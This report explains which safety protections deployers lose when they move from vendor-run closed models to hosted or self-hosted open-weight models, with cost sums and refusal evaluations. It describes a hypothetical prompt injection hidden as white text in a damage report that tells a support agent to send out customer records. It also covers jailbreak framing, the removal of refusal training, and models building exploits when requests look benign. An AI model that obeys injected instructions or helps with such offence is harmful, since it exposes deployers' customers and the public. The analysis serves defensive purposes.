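# What safety protections are lost when deployers switch to cheaper self-hosted models

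## Four ways to run a model, and where the safeguards sit in each

A large language model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model by sending text to the developer's service and receiving text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. A company that uses a model in its products or operations (the deployer) can buy access from a closed model's developer (the vendor) or self-host, which means running an open-weight model on servers it controls, whether owned or rented. The choice matters for safety because some protections are part of a model, while others run on the vendor's computers and are lost when the deployer leaves.

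Many deployers are moving towards open weights. Vercel, a software company, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to many models. Open-weight models handled about 11% of the gateway's traffic in April 2026 and 62% by late August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), which cautions that one gateway does not represent the whole market.

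Intercom made such a move in March 2026 with its customer-service agent, Fin. Fin's answers had always come from a vendor's model, most recently Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reported that nearly all of Fin's English chat and email conversations now ran on the company's own model, Apex. According to The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026), Intercom built Apex by further training an undisclosed open-weight model on its own data. Neither account identifies the servers that run Apex, though *Cost of Serving LLMs* (2025), by Intercom engineer Ivanovici, describes earlier tests of open-weight models on rented Amazon machines.

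### One email, before and after the switch

A hypothetical retailer has an AI support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and attaches the courier's damage report. Someone has added an instruction to the report, in white text on the white page, for any AI system that reads it to send the retailer's customer list to an outside address.

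While the retailer uses a vendor's service, the email first reaches the retailer's own harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its tool calls. The harness combines the email, the report and the retailer's standing instructions into one request and sends it to the vendor. There, a classifier (a separate model or detector that screens text) can block the request before the main model responds. If the request gets through, the main model's training may lead it to decline a harmful request or ignore the white text.

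Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers that can decline a request before the model produces any output or partway through its answer. When a classifier declines partway through, Anthropic tells deployers to discard the partial answer. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, this mid-answer check began with the Claude 4 models.

The model's answer in this case is a request to look up an order. It goes back to the retailer, where the harness either runs it or blocks it. If the lookup runs, the harness sends the order details to the vendor as a new request, which goes through the same checks. The retailer may want a member of staff to approve refund requests from the model. The vendor may also log the traffic and search it later for signs of abuse.

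After the switch, the same email reaches the same harness, which now sends it to a machine that the retailer controls. No classifier screens the request unless the retailer has installed one. The open-weight model, with whatever training its developer gave it, processes the whole email, including the white line. Nothing checks the model's answer before it goes out. The rule about staff approval for refunds works as before because it was always the retailer's. A record of the exchange exists only if the retailer keeps one.

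After the switch, the retailer keeps the harness but loses the vendor's classifiers and monitoring. The change in training is easier to miss. The closed model's training is in its weights, which the retailer no longer uses, so the retailer now depends on how another developer chose to train the replacement model.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, divides safeguards into model-level and system-level. Model-level safeguards are trained into the weights, such as through refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests. System-level safeguards, such as classifiers and usage monitors, run outside the model.

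CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model, shows that system-level safeguards can be removed while the refusals in a model's weights stay active. CAISI measured the full capabilities of closed American models using versions modified in this way. It measured their safety using the public configuration, which includes classifiers. CAISI downloaded the open-weight models and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding anything, to match how they would run "if self-hosted". This setup represents the minimum protection, since a careful deployer would add the system-level safeguards that the download lacks.

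The two groups also work differently. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that filters "act as a barrier" but "don't directly influence the model's behavior". After a classifier blocks a request, the model is still just as likely to answer it when run without the classifier.

When the retailer downloads an open-weight model, it gets the developer's refusal training but no classifier or monitoring. Kim (2026), in *The Open-Weight Problem*, writes that the company serving a closed model can monitor its use, add guardrails, and stop users from retraining it, and that open-weight models generally lack all three protections by default. Kim counts refusal training among the guardrails. Kim's claim is close to right for someone planning misuse, since anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, but it is too broad for the retailer,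 which has no wish to remove them.

### The four arrangements

Two other arrangements fall between the vendor's own service and self-hosting. A cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google can sell access to a vendor's closed model. In a hosted open-weight service, a third party runs an open-weight model and charges by the token (a word or part of one). Constellation Research expects businesses to adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting, because a hosting company can run the hardware for them.

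| Arrangement | Refusal training | Classifiers | Monitoring | Sandbox (isolated space where an agent's code runs) | Later fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own service | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, for code on its servers; deployer, for its own tools | Vendor |
| Closed model through a cloud platform | Vendor | Vendor, with the cloud company's own filters on some platforms | Cloud company, vendor or both | Vendor on some platforms; otherwise deployer | Vendor, though the cloud company may set retirement dates |
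| Hosted open-weight service | Model's developer | Host on some services; optional or absent on others | Varies; some hosts keep no prompts or answers | Usually deployer | Developer publishes new weights; host chooses what to serve |
| Self-hosting | Model's developer; deployer can alter it | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Developer publishes new weights; deployer installs them |

Arrangements within the cloud row vary considerably. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the machines, and Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* states that Anthropic's staff have no access to them. AWS also handles monitoring. Under the terms in its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to the Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review what classifiers flag, and does not share the stored text with the model's developer.

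AWS also sells access to Claude through Claude Platform on AWS. According to AWS, Anthropic operates this service, and AWS handles only log-in, access control and billing. The service includes code execution in Anthropic's managed sandbox, according to AWS's *Feature support*, but Bedrock does not. A deployer that switches between the two products keeps the same model and cloud account but changes who monitors its traffic and who isolates its code.

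Microsoft and Google divide the work differently. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates Claude on Microsoft's platform and reviews the content that its safety systems flag, but customers who choose to have the model on Microsoft's own infrastructure get no hosted code execution. For the most capable Claude and GPT models, Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* provides for both Google and the model's developer to run classifiers over logs that Google keeps for up to 30 days. Customers who want Claude Fable 5 must agree to share that data with Anthropic. Google also runs its own filter for images of child sexual abuse, separate from the filters that come with Anthropic's models.

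The vendor's classifiers probably run on every cloud that offers the model, at least for Claude. Anthropic's billing rules for classifier refusals "apply on every platform", which suggests the classifiers do too. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, also warns its customers that Anthropic may run risk classifiers on their prompts and outputs.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of data storage for its most capable models on every platform that offers them, but AWS exempts customers in one enterprise programme until the end of 2026. Model retirement dates can also vary by platform, because Anthropic lets cloud companies set them on the platforms they operate.

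Hosted open-weight services have the opposite default. Fireworks, one of the larger hosts, does not log or store prompts or answers for open models unless the customer opts in, according to its *Zero Data Retention*. One of its interfaces stores conversations for 30 days by default, but this is a convenience that the customer can turn off. At Together AI, another host, storage depends on a setting that the customer's administrators control. Together AI says it stores text to improve its products and does not mention abuse. Privacy is part of what these companies sell, and a host that keeps no text cannot search it later for misuse.

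Safety classifiers are often optional. Together AI's *Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard* (2023) introduced a downloadable classifier from Meta that customers had to switch on with a parameter in each request. Microsoft is more protective with models from its catalogue that customers use without managing servers. According to its *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm are on by default, though customers can turn them off. The filters also do not apply if the customer reaches the model through a different programming interface, so a deployer could lose them without noticing.

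The clearest comparison is on Bedrock, where AWS hosts both closed and open-weight models from OpenAI. AWS keeps flagged traffic to the closed models for abuse detection, but exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models from that rule. It may still run its general automated checks on both.

With self-hosting, all of this becomes the deployer's job. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) lists access controls, logging, monitoring, adversarial testing and the enforcement of usage rules. A vendor can improve a classifier overnight, and every customer benefits without doing anything. If researchers find a weakness in an open-weight model, its developer can publish a better version, but the retailer's server keeps running the old one until somebody replaces it.

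### Who the attacker is

In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, perhaps by presenting a request for malware as a scene in a novel. In a prompt injection, a third-party attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the user may be innocent, like the customer with the broken lamp. CAISI calls this agent hijacking, and tests for it by planting instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office and checking whether the agent carries out any of the attacker's task.

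The two need different defences. A request for malware is harmful in itself, so the model can refuse it or a classifier can flag it based on its content. "Send this file to this address" is an ordinary request to an office agent, and whether it is an attack depends on who is asking.

The distinction between jailbreaks and injection is a little less clear for an email agent, since anyone can write to a help desk. A sender who asks the agent for malware is attempting a jailbreak. But if the sender tells it to export other customers' records, an outsider is giving orders to the retailer's software, and the retailer needs defences against injection whether or not the sender is a customer.

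### Whom each safeguard protects

A safeguard may protect the public from a malicious user, the deployer from outside attackers or the model's own mistakes, the people who use the product, or the vendor's own interests. Anthropic's classifiers sort refusals into categories. Those for cyber and biological harm mainly protect the public. Two others protect Anthropic by stopping requests that could help build competing AI models and attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning. No listed category covers prompt injection, the attack in the damage report. When the retailer gives up these classifiers, it loses safeguards that mostly protected others.

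A deployer may even be relieved to lose these safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless security and life-science work can trigger its classifiers. AWS also acknowledges that safety mechanisms of this kind cannot distinguish malicious intent from legitimate business needs, such as a police analyst reviewing threats or a clinic processing notes from a crisis.

Monitoring brings the deployer both risks and benefits. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk, warns an organisation whose traffic repeatedly scores high, and cuts off its access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. This benefits the public, but the deployer could lose its service because of one bad customer. If the deployer attaches a stable identifier to each user, OpenAI can give it more useful feedback about violations, and the deployer can trace the abuse to a single person. A retailer that self-hosts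 loses this feedback along with the risk of a ban. Some deployers had already taken on part of the monitoring before any switch, because customers whom OpenAI exempts from its normal abuse logs become responsible for making sure that their users follow its policies.

The retailer's protection from outsiders, and from an agent that refunds the wrong order, depends much more on its own harness and sandbox. OpenAI treats the review of tool use inside an application as separate from the cybersecurity safeguards on its service. One exception is task adherence, a Microsoft content-safety category that checks for tool calls that don't match what the user asked for. A deployer that relied on it would lose a check on the model's mistakes. Self-harm filters also matter, because some of the retailer's customers will write to its help desk in distress.

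Any single switch probably reduces the public's protection only slightly. Somebody who wants help with a pathogen can download the same weights directly, so most of the reduction came when the developer published them. The lamp retailer's agent matters to the public mainly because it gives access to people who would never set up a model themselves. An agent that can only discuss orders and refunds offers them very little, while a general-purpose assistant on a public website offers a good deal more.

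## What companies save by switching, and when owning the servers pays

Deployers accept these losses mainly because open-weight models are cheaper. Nagle and Yue (2025) measured the price difference in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of closed and open models. In the summer of 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23, about an eighth as much.

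These averages give more weight to heavily used models and cover only the input price, which customers pay for the text they send to a model. Output costs more. In November 2025, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5 and $10 per million output tokens. A deployer whose application wrote long answers would have paid well over $1.86.

Nagle and Yue attribute most of the gap to competition. Sixteen companies on OpenRouter hosted DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, and competed on price and speed. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5, and the services that sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 all charged the same. Competition pushes the price of a hosted open model towards the cost of running it, so a deployer would save little by running the same model itself.

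Even so, closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and took 96% of the revenue, although open models scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science. Nagle and Yue could not establish why customers stayed, but they mention brand, reliability and safety features as possible influences. Some of the higher price may therefore have been payment for the vendor's protections. Another reason, Nagle told Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, is that companies build a whole set of tools around a closed model, and replacing it is expensive in the short run.

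Many customers have since switched to open-weight models, and the price gap has hardly changed. In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but accounted for 14% of estimated spending (Vaughan-Nichols, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026). Those shares imply that an open-weight token again cost about an eighth as much as a closed one. By October, the open-weight share of tokens had passed 70% (heise online, 2026).

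The price gap is narrower among the strongest models. In August 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 had a list price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 5 had a list price of $5 and $25, according to DoiT, a cloud consultancy. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares prices with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability. In September, the best open model scored three points below the best closed model and cost 60% as much. The report also lists an open model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. The eightfold average is probably due in large part to companies choosing small, cheap models for easy work.

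### Price per token and cost per task

Token prices can mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. A model with half the price per token costs more to run if it uses three times as many tokens. In September 2025, CAISI compared four American models with three from DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. CAISI reports this for only one of the four American models, so the result does not show that American models are cheaper in general.

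In a private test in July 2026, the Belgian research centre imec gave the same 64 programming tasks to several models. According to imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), the tasks cost $98 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and $92 on the open-weight GLM-5.2 through a paid service. Both solved about 40 tasks, so at the top of the market the open model was only 6% cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller open model, cost $2.13 but solved about 27, and that price excludes the work of finding its failures and redoing those tasks.

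Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) compares eleven open-weight and eight closed models by cost per task. Ornn, which sells data on computing prices, found that the cheapest open model of a given ability usually cost about a fifth as much as a comparable closed one. At some ability levels, though, a closed model was cheaper. A deployer therefore can't know what a switch would save until it tests candidates on its own work, which for the retailer means real emails and refund requests.

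### Who has switched, and to what

AT&T, the US telecoms company, uses about 45 billion tokens a day. Tan reports in *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* that open models' share of the company's AI use rose from 20% in May 2026 to 40% by September, and may reach 60% in the coming months. AT&T uses American open models such as Google's Gemma and has avoided Chinese ones.

Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy* describes how AT&T decides which work to move to open models. The company assumes open models are six to ten months behind closed ones. It looks for uses where it deployed a closed model more than a year ago, since an open model should now be able to do the same work. These older uses account for about a quarter of its tokens. AT&T also built a router that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it well, with harder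 requests going to a premium model.

Markus (2026), AT&T's chief data and AI officer, writes in *The Tokenomics Equation* that the router can change models partway through a conversation. Unlike a simple switch, this can split a conversation between a closed model and an open one, so that the vendor's classifiers check only some of the turns.

The published figures for AT&T's savings measure different things. Markus told Tan that AT&T was saving up to 80% on AI costs compared with earlier in the year, but wrote in his own article that the router cuts costs by as much as 90%. In *The Pulse*, Gergely presents 56% as the cut in AT&T's whole AI bill. The AT&T executive he quotes said only that the cost of some advanced tasks, such as coding, fell by as much as 56%, with a 2% drop in quality.

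Across the whole company, AT&T's daily volume grew from about 8 billion tokens to 45 billion in a year while its costs stayed fairly flat, which implies that its cost per token fell by roughly 80%. Open models, routing and the reuse of stored text all contributed. Once a model has processed the earlier part of a conversation, the service can cache the result and charge about a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. Changing models loses the cache, so moving to a cheaper model halfway through a long task can increase the bill.

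Uber moved some of its programming work to hosted open-weight services. Gergely reports that its most expensive open-weight model costs $0.30 per code review, compared with $0.50 to $2.50 for closed models. Uber's cost per AI session fell by 52%, but not all of that reduction came from open models. Uber also cached more text, chose models more carefully and set them to use less effort on each request.

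Pinterest is closer to self-hosting. It trains open-weight models further on its own data and runs them in what its chief executive calls "our secure cloud infrastructure". He told investors on an earnings call that each transaction cost less than 8% of what it would with a comparable closed model. Companies have an incentive to present flattering numbers on these calls, and the figure may exclude the cost of the engineers who train and maintain the models.

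Lindy, a startup with about 25 employees, sells AI assistants that manage email and calendars. In June 2026 it announced that it had moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek-V4. NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that Lindy had been spending more on Anthropic than on payroll, and that DeepSeek was ten times cheaper. According to The Decoder, an American company hosts the model, so Lindy too uses a hosted open-weight service. Škvorc (2026), the Lindy engineer who did the work, says the switch still took weeks of rewriting prompts and testing.

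### How common self-hosting is

Nobody has a good count of self-hosted models, because their traffic does not pass through OpenRouter or Vercel. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Indirect evidence suggests that self-hosting is still uncommon. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reports that in August 2026 open-weight models of any kind were "far from the norm" in large companies, outside niches such as highly regulated industries. PwC's chief AI engineer told Kulp that clients were asking about open-weight models but that he did not yet see them used at scale.

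In June 2026, open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, but only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran one in production, according to Constellation Research. The token share can be higher than the customer share because a few heavy users can produce most of the tokens.

The hosting company Together AI says its traffic grew in nine months from about 30 billion tokens a month to more than 400 trillion. Fireworks, another host, says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day, nearly 900 times AT&T's total use. Both figures are self-reported, but they fit Constellation Research's expectation that open weights will spread faster than self-hosting. For most companies that switch, the protections that matter are probably the hosting company's.

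### Reasons other than cost

Some deployers would self-host even if it saved no money. Falconer (2026), who works for the software company Confluent, writes in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* that hospitals, law firms and banks often cannot send data to an outside service. With self-hosting, the data can stay on the deployer's own machines, whereas a hosted service receives the customer's text even if it promises to delete it. Fortune (2026) reports the same motive from a user who puts the cost of a capable local computer at about $30,000.

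Deployers also switch to customise their models, though they don't need to run their own servers to do so. Pinterest says further training on its own data made open models better than closed ones for its purposes. Fireworks says more than 95% of its traffic goes to models specialised on customers' data.

Companies also want to depend less on a single vendor. The head of Smartsheet, which makes work-management software, told Kulp that software companies see open weights as a hedge against unpredictable token prices. An executive at SmartBear, another software company, worried that an AI lab could release a product that competed with his. Holding the weights helps with both problems, because no vendor can withdraw a model the deployer already has or raise its price.

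Few companies stop using closed models entirely. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, found that companies were matching models to tasks and keeping the strongest closed models for hard problems. A company that does this has to understand two sets of safeguards, and those on its cheaper models are likely to be weaker.

### The break-even point

A deployer that moves from a paid service to its own servers replaces a bill that grows with every token by one that is mostly fixed. The switch pays once the deployer uses more than a certain number of tokens a month, T*:

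T* = (G + S) / (p − c)

G is the monthly rent for GPUs, the chips that run the model, and S is the monthly cost of the staff who look after them. The deployer no longer pays the old price per token, p, but does pay any extra running cost per token, c.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 the H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the transaction price, renting eight H100s for a month (730 hours) costs about $16,000. Assuming another $20,000 for staff and no other running costs, the monthly total is about $36,000.

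The deployer breaks even at about 19 billion tokens a month if its servers replace a closed model that costs $1.86 per million tokens. The retailer's support agent would have to handle nearly two million emails a month to use that many, assuming 10,000 tokens per email. AT&T uses as many in about ten hours. If the servers replace a hosted open model at $0.23 per million tokens, the break-even point rises to about 157 billion tokens a month, because the hosted model was already cheap.

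The break-even point is lower when compared with current prices for strong closed models. Claude Sonnet 5 costs an average of $7 per million tokens at a ratio of two input tokens to one output token, so the same $36,000 breaks even at about 5 billion tokens. This assumes that eight H100s can run a model good enough to replace Sonnet 5, and that the deployer was not already getting a discount for cached text.

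### What eight GPUs can process

With a small model, eight H100s can easily process enough tokens to reach either break-even point. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) reports that a single H100 running Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open-weight model, generated 9,271 output tokens a second while processing twice as many input tokens. At that rate, eight H100s could process about 585 billion input and output tokens a month.

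But real servers are idle much of the time. Demand for an office tool drops at night, while the company still pays rent on the servers. imec cites average GPU use of 15–22% for companies' internal developer tools. At 20%, the eight H100s would process about 117 billion tokens a month, which is more than the 19 billion needed to undercut the average closed model but less than the 157 billion needed to undercut a hosted open one. Hosts also charge less than the $0.23 average for many small models, which raises the volume needed to undercut them.

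Patil's measurements show how much idle time costs. The cost per million output tokens is the hourly rent divided by the number of tokens, in millions, produced in an hour. An H100 rented at Microsoft's price of $6.98 an hour produced 255 tokens a second from a small Llama model when it received one request a second, which works out to $7.60 per million. With enough requests to keep the GPU full, the same model produced 6,238 tokens a second at $0.31 per million. However, customers would have waited several seconds for an answer to begin, so an interactive service could not run at that load.

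Ornn estimates a similar spread, with computing alone costing $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens on fully used rented GPUs and $0.29 to $0.98 under more realistic conditions. A small business can have too little use for its hardware to recover the cost quickly. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates that one consumer graphics card processing a million tokens a day would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to pay for itself.

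Large models are much harder to serve. On eight B200s, a newer and more expensive Nvidia GPU, imec got only about 175 output tokens a second from GLM-5.2 across all users, or 0.46 billion in a month of continuous work. With only eight people using it at once, GLM-5.2 took three times as long to complete a task as Anthropic's coding tool. The monthly total excludes input tokens. Coding agents send many of these because they resend the conversation at each step, but up to 98% come from the cache at a discount. For work like this, cost per task is a better measure than tokens.

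By that measure, imec found that owning the eight B200s cost less than using the paid services if the machine was busy at least 15% of the time. The calculation spreads the purchase price over five years and leaves out power, maintenance and staff. At full load, the machine could do work that would cost about $42,500 a month at Opus 4.8's prices, while the hardware costs about $6,000 a month. Adding $20,000 a month for staff raises the required load to 61%, far above typical use.

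In July, running the 64 tasks on the same machine, rented, cost $71, or about $5.29 per B200 GPU-hour. That was less than the $98 that imec paid for Opus 4.8. By 28 November the B200's implied rental price was $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and at that price the tasks would cost $128. The two rental prices come from different kinds of data, so the real increase may be smaller, but a deployer that rents still faces unpredictable prices.

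Running the tasks on the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $2.13 through DeepSeek's own service and $7.19 on four rented H200 GPUs. A deployer that bought the GPUs would have to keep them 89% busy, day and night for five years, to match DeepSeek's price.

Growth doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Once a server is full, the deployer has to rent enough GPUs for another complete copy of the model, which the cost formula in *From Hype to ROI* (2026) allows for. The bill then jumps, and the new copy starts out mostly idle. T* is therefore valid only up to the capacity of the GPUs in G.

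### The cost of putting protection back

These sums include staff to keep the servers running, but not the cost of replacing the vendor's classifiers and monitoring. If the deployer spends an assumed $20,000 more a month on people to test the system, read alerts and respond to abuse, and an assumed $0.05 per million tokens on a guard model (a downloadable classifier), fixed costs rise to $56,000 a month and the saving per million tokens falls from $1.86 to $1.81. The break-even point then rises from about 19 billion tokens a month to about 31 billion.

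| What self-hosting replaces | Price avoided per million tokens | Break-even without protection | Break-even with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, two input tokens per output token | $7.00 | 5 billion tokens a month | 8 billion |
| Average closed model, 2025 | $1.86 | 19 billion | 31 billion |
| Average hosted open model, 2025 | $0.23 | 157 billion | 311 billion |

The last row assumes that the host's price includes equivalent protection. If the host offered no classifiers or monitoring, the deployer would have needed to pay for protection anyway, so the break-even point would stay near 157 billion.

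A deployer that uses between 19 and 31 billion tokens a month saves money by switching from the average closed model only if it omits the protection. At 25 billion tokens, self-hosting without protection saves about $10,500 a month, and adding protection turns that saving into a loss of about $10,750. Protection is therefore an obvious thing to cut for a manager who has promised savings. The temptation is weaker at 100 billion tokens, where protection reduces the monthly saving from $150,000 to $125,000.

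Almost all of the added cost is for staff. At 25 billion tokens, the guard model costs $1,250 a month, and installing it without hiring anyone raises the break-even point from 19 billion tokens to 20 billion. Cost is therefore a poor reason to go without one. Deployers are more likely to save money by installing a guard model and having nobody check what it blocks, what it misses or whether an attacker has found a way around it.

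A company running a large model on a single machine with eight B200s, like imec's, would not save enough to pay for the staff. Hardware, operating staff and protection staff would together cost $46,000 a month, while the machine can do at most $42,500 of work a month at Opus 4.8's prices. Ten such machines sharing the same staff would break even at about 24% load.

Switching to a hosted open model avoids the fixed cost of servers, but the savings still have to cover staff. If the retailer used a billion tokens a month, it would save about $1,630 by switching from the average closed model. That is more than enough for a $50 guard model but far less than the $20,000 needed for staff. The retailer would have to use about 13 billion tokens a month for the savings to cover both.

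The retailer is tempted not to replace the vendor's classifiers partly because it would bear the whole cost, while the classifiers mostly protect other people. A vendor spreads the cost of its safety staff over all its customers. If the retailer hired its own team for $20,000 a month, it would pay $20 per million tokens, while AT&T, at 45 billion tokens a day, would pay about 1.5 cents per million for the same team.

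## Refusal training: the protection that travels with the weights

The retailer would have to pay for new classifiers and for people to monitor them, but refusal training comes with the downloaded model at no extra cost. The protection it gives depends on the work the model's developer put into it, which varies enormously between developers.

### How a model learns to refuse

In the first stage of training, a language model learns only to predict text, which doesn't teach it to refuse requests. The developer then trains it on examples of how it should respond. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this second stage in detail for Beam, the first open-weight model from the AI company Reflection.

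Reflection gave a model a written safety policy and a request, and had it write several answers, each with its reasoning. A judge model removed any answer that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another model rewrote the remaining reasoning as general thinking about safety that no longer recited the policy. Reflection then trained on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model had to learn to reach the right answer without it.

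Reflection repeated this in rounds. After each round, it looked for prompts that still produced harmful help or needless refusals and added them to the next round's examples. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the training data at this stage.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model responds to practice requests, a judge model scores each response, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A response to a harmful request passes if it refuses or steers the user towards something safer. Refusing a harmless request fails. Reflection used five harmful requests for every harmless one. Most were single questions, but the set also included jailbreaks, longer conversations and tasks for agents with tools.

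On Reflection's own test, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Refusal training therefore creates a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests, but the trained model still answers some of them and fails to answer some harmless ones.

All of this training adjusts the weights, so the refusals work on any server that runs the file. There is no separate list of forbidden topics that the retailer could forget to copy, and the model doesn't need to contact its developer to refuse.

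For the same reason, anyone who holds the weights can adjust them again until the refusals are gone. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for someone with that access. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared intact models from two open-weight families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, with versions whose refusals had been removed. The difference in dangerous biological, chemical and cyber capabilities grew with model size, because larger models have more knowledge for refusals to withhold.

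The ability to reverse refusal training is mainly a problem for the public. The retailer's customers can send text to its agent but cannot alter the weights, so they would have to jailbreak the agent to get past its refusals. The retailer still needs to check whose copy of the model it downloads, because anyone can redistribute a version with the refusals removed.

### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

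In July 2026, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released three weeks earlier. The assessment compared bare downloads of GLM-5.2 and two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, with the American models Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, which had their vendors' classifiers on.

CAISI first sent each model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, such as developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or evading common defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cyber tasks also have legitimate uses. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and when it did answer, the jailbreak tended to make the answer less detailed.

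The second test gave the models 10 agent tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The agent receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before the model or its vendor's safeguards stopped the work, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

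In the third test, on sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI scored whether the models answered and how much relevant detail they gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

These results cannot separate the American models' refusal training from their classifiers, and the classifiers may account for much of the difference. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested refusals in biology on Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro in May and again in July. The model's refusal rate on risky questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and Google's filters produced none of the refusals in May but almost all of them in July. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested biology agents, providers' filters also produced more refusals than the models themselves in most combinations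 of model and harness. A filter can act before the model can refuse, so these counts don't show what the models would have done alone. Deployers therefore cannot assume that a closed model's refusal rate reflects its training.

### Why a model refuses the request but does the work

CAISI's first two tests covered related work, but GLM-5.2 responded to them in opposite ways, probably because of the wording. All 30 requests in the first test stated a bad purpose. The ExploitBench tasks state no such purpose, and a security researcher might assign the same work to show how serious a flaw is. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with cyber offence when a request is not framed as openly malicious.

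The form of the task probably also affects whether a model refuses. An agent building an exploit reads a file, compiles a program, runs it, looks at the crash and tries again, and each step resembles ordinary debugging. A model that learned to refuse mainly from single questions may have seen few examples in which the harm emerged only from a long series of harmless-looking actions.

Beam shows a similar gap in biology, even though Reflection included agent tasks in its training. On BioTIER, Beam refused 62.9% of the questions in the most dangerous category, which covers topics such as getting around the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. In a separate test, Reflection gave Beam tools and asked it to redesign DNA sequences to evade such screening. None of its responses counted as refusals, though this test used a stricter definition that counted only explicit statements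 of unwillingness. Beam's low average score of 27.9% was due to lack of skill, not refusal training.

This gap matters because many deployers are buying models to run as agents. A deployer that tests GLM-5.2 by typing in a few shocking questions would see it refuse most of them, but would learn little about how it behaves when using tools.

### Other tests of Chinese open-weight models

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found even fewer refusals. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber work and dual-use biology (research that can be used for good or harm). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI reached GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service, so this was not a test of self-hosting. But the result suggests that a deployer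 who moves from Z.ai's service to its own server would lose little blocking in these two areas.

CAISI saw GLM-5.2 refuse most malicious cyber requests. SaferAI's result is compatible with this if SaferAI's tasks were more like ExploitBench than like CAISI's 30 requests.

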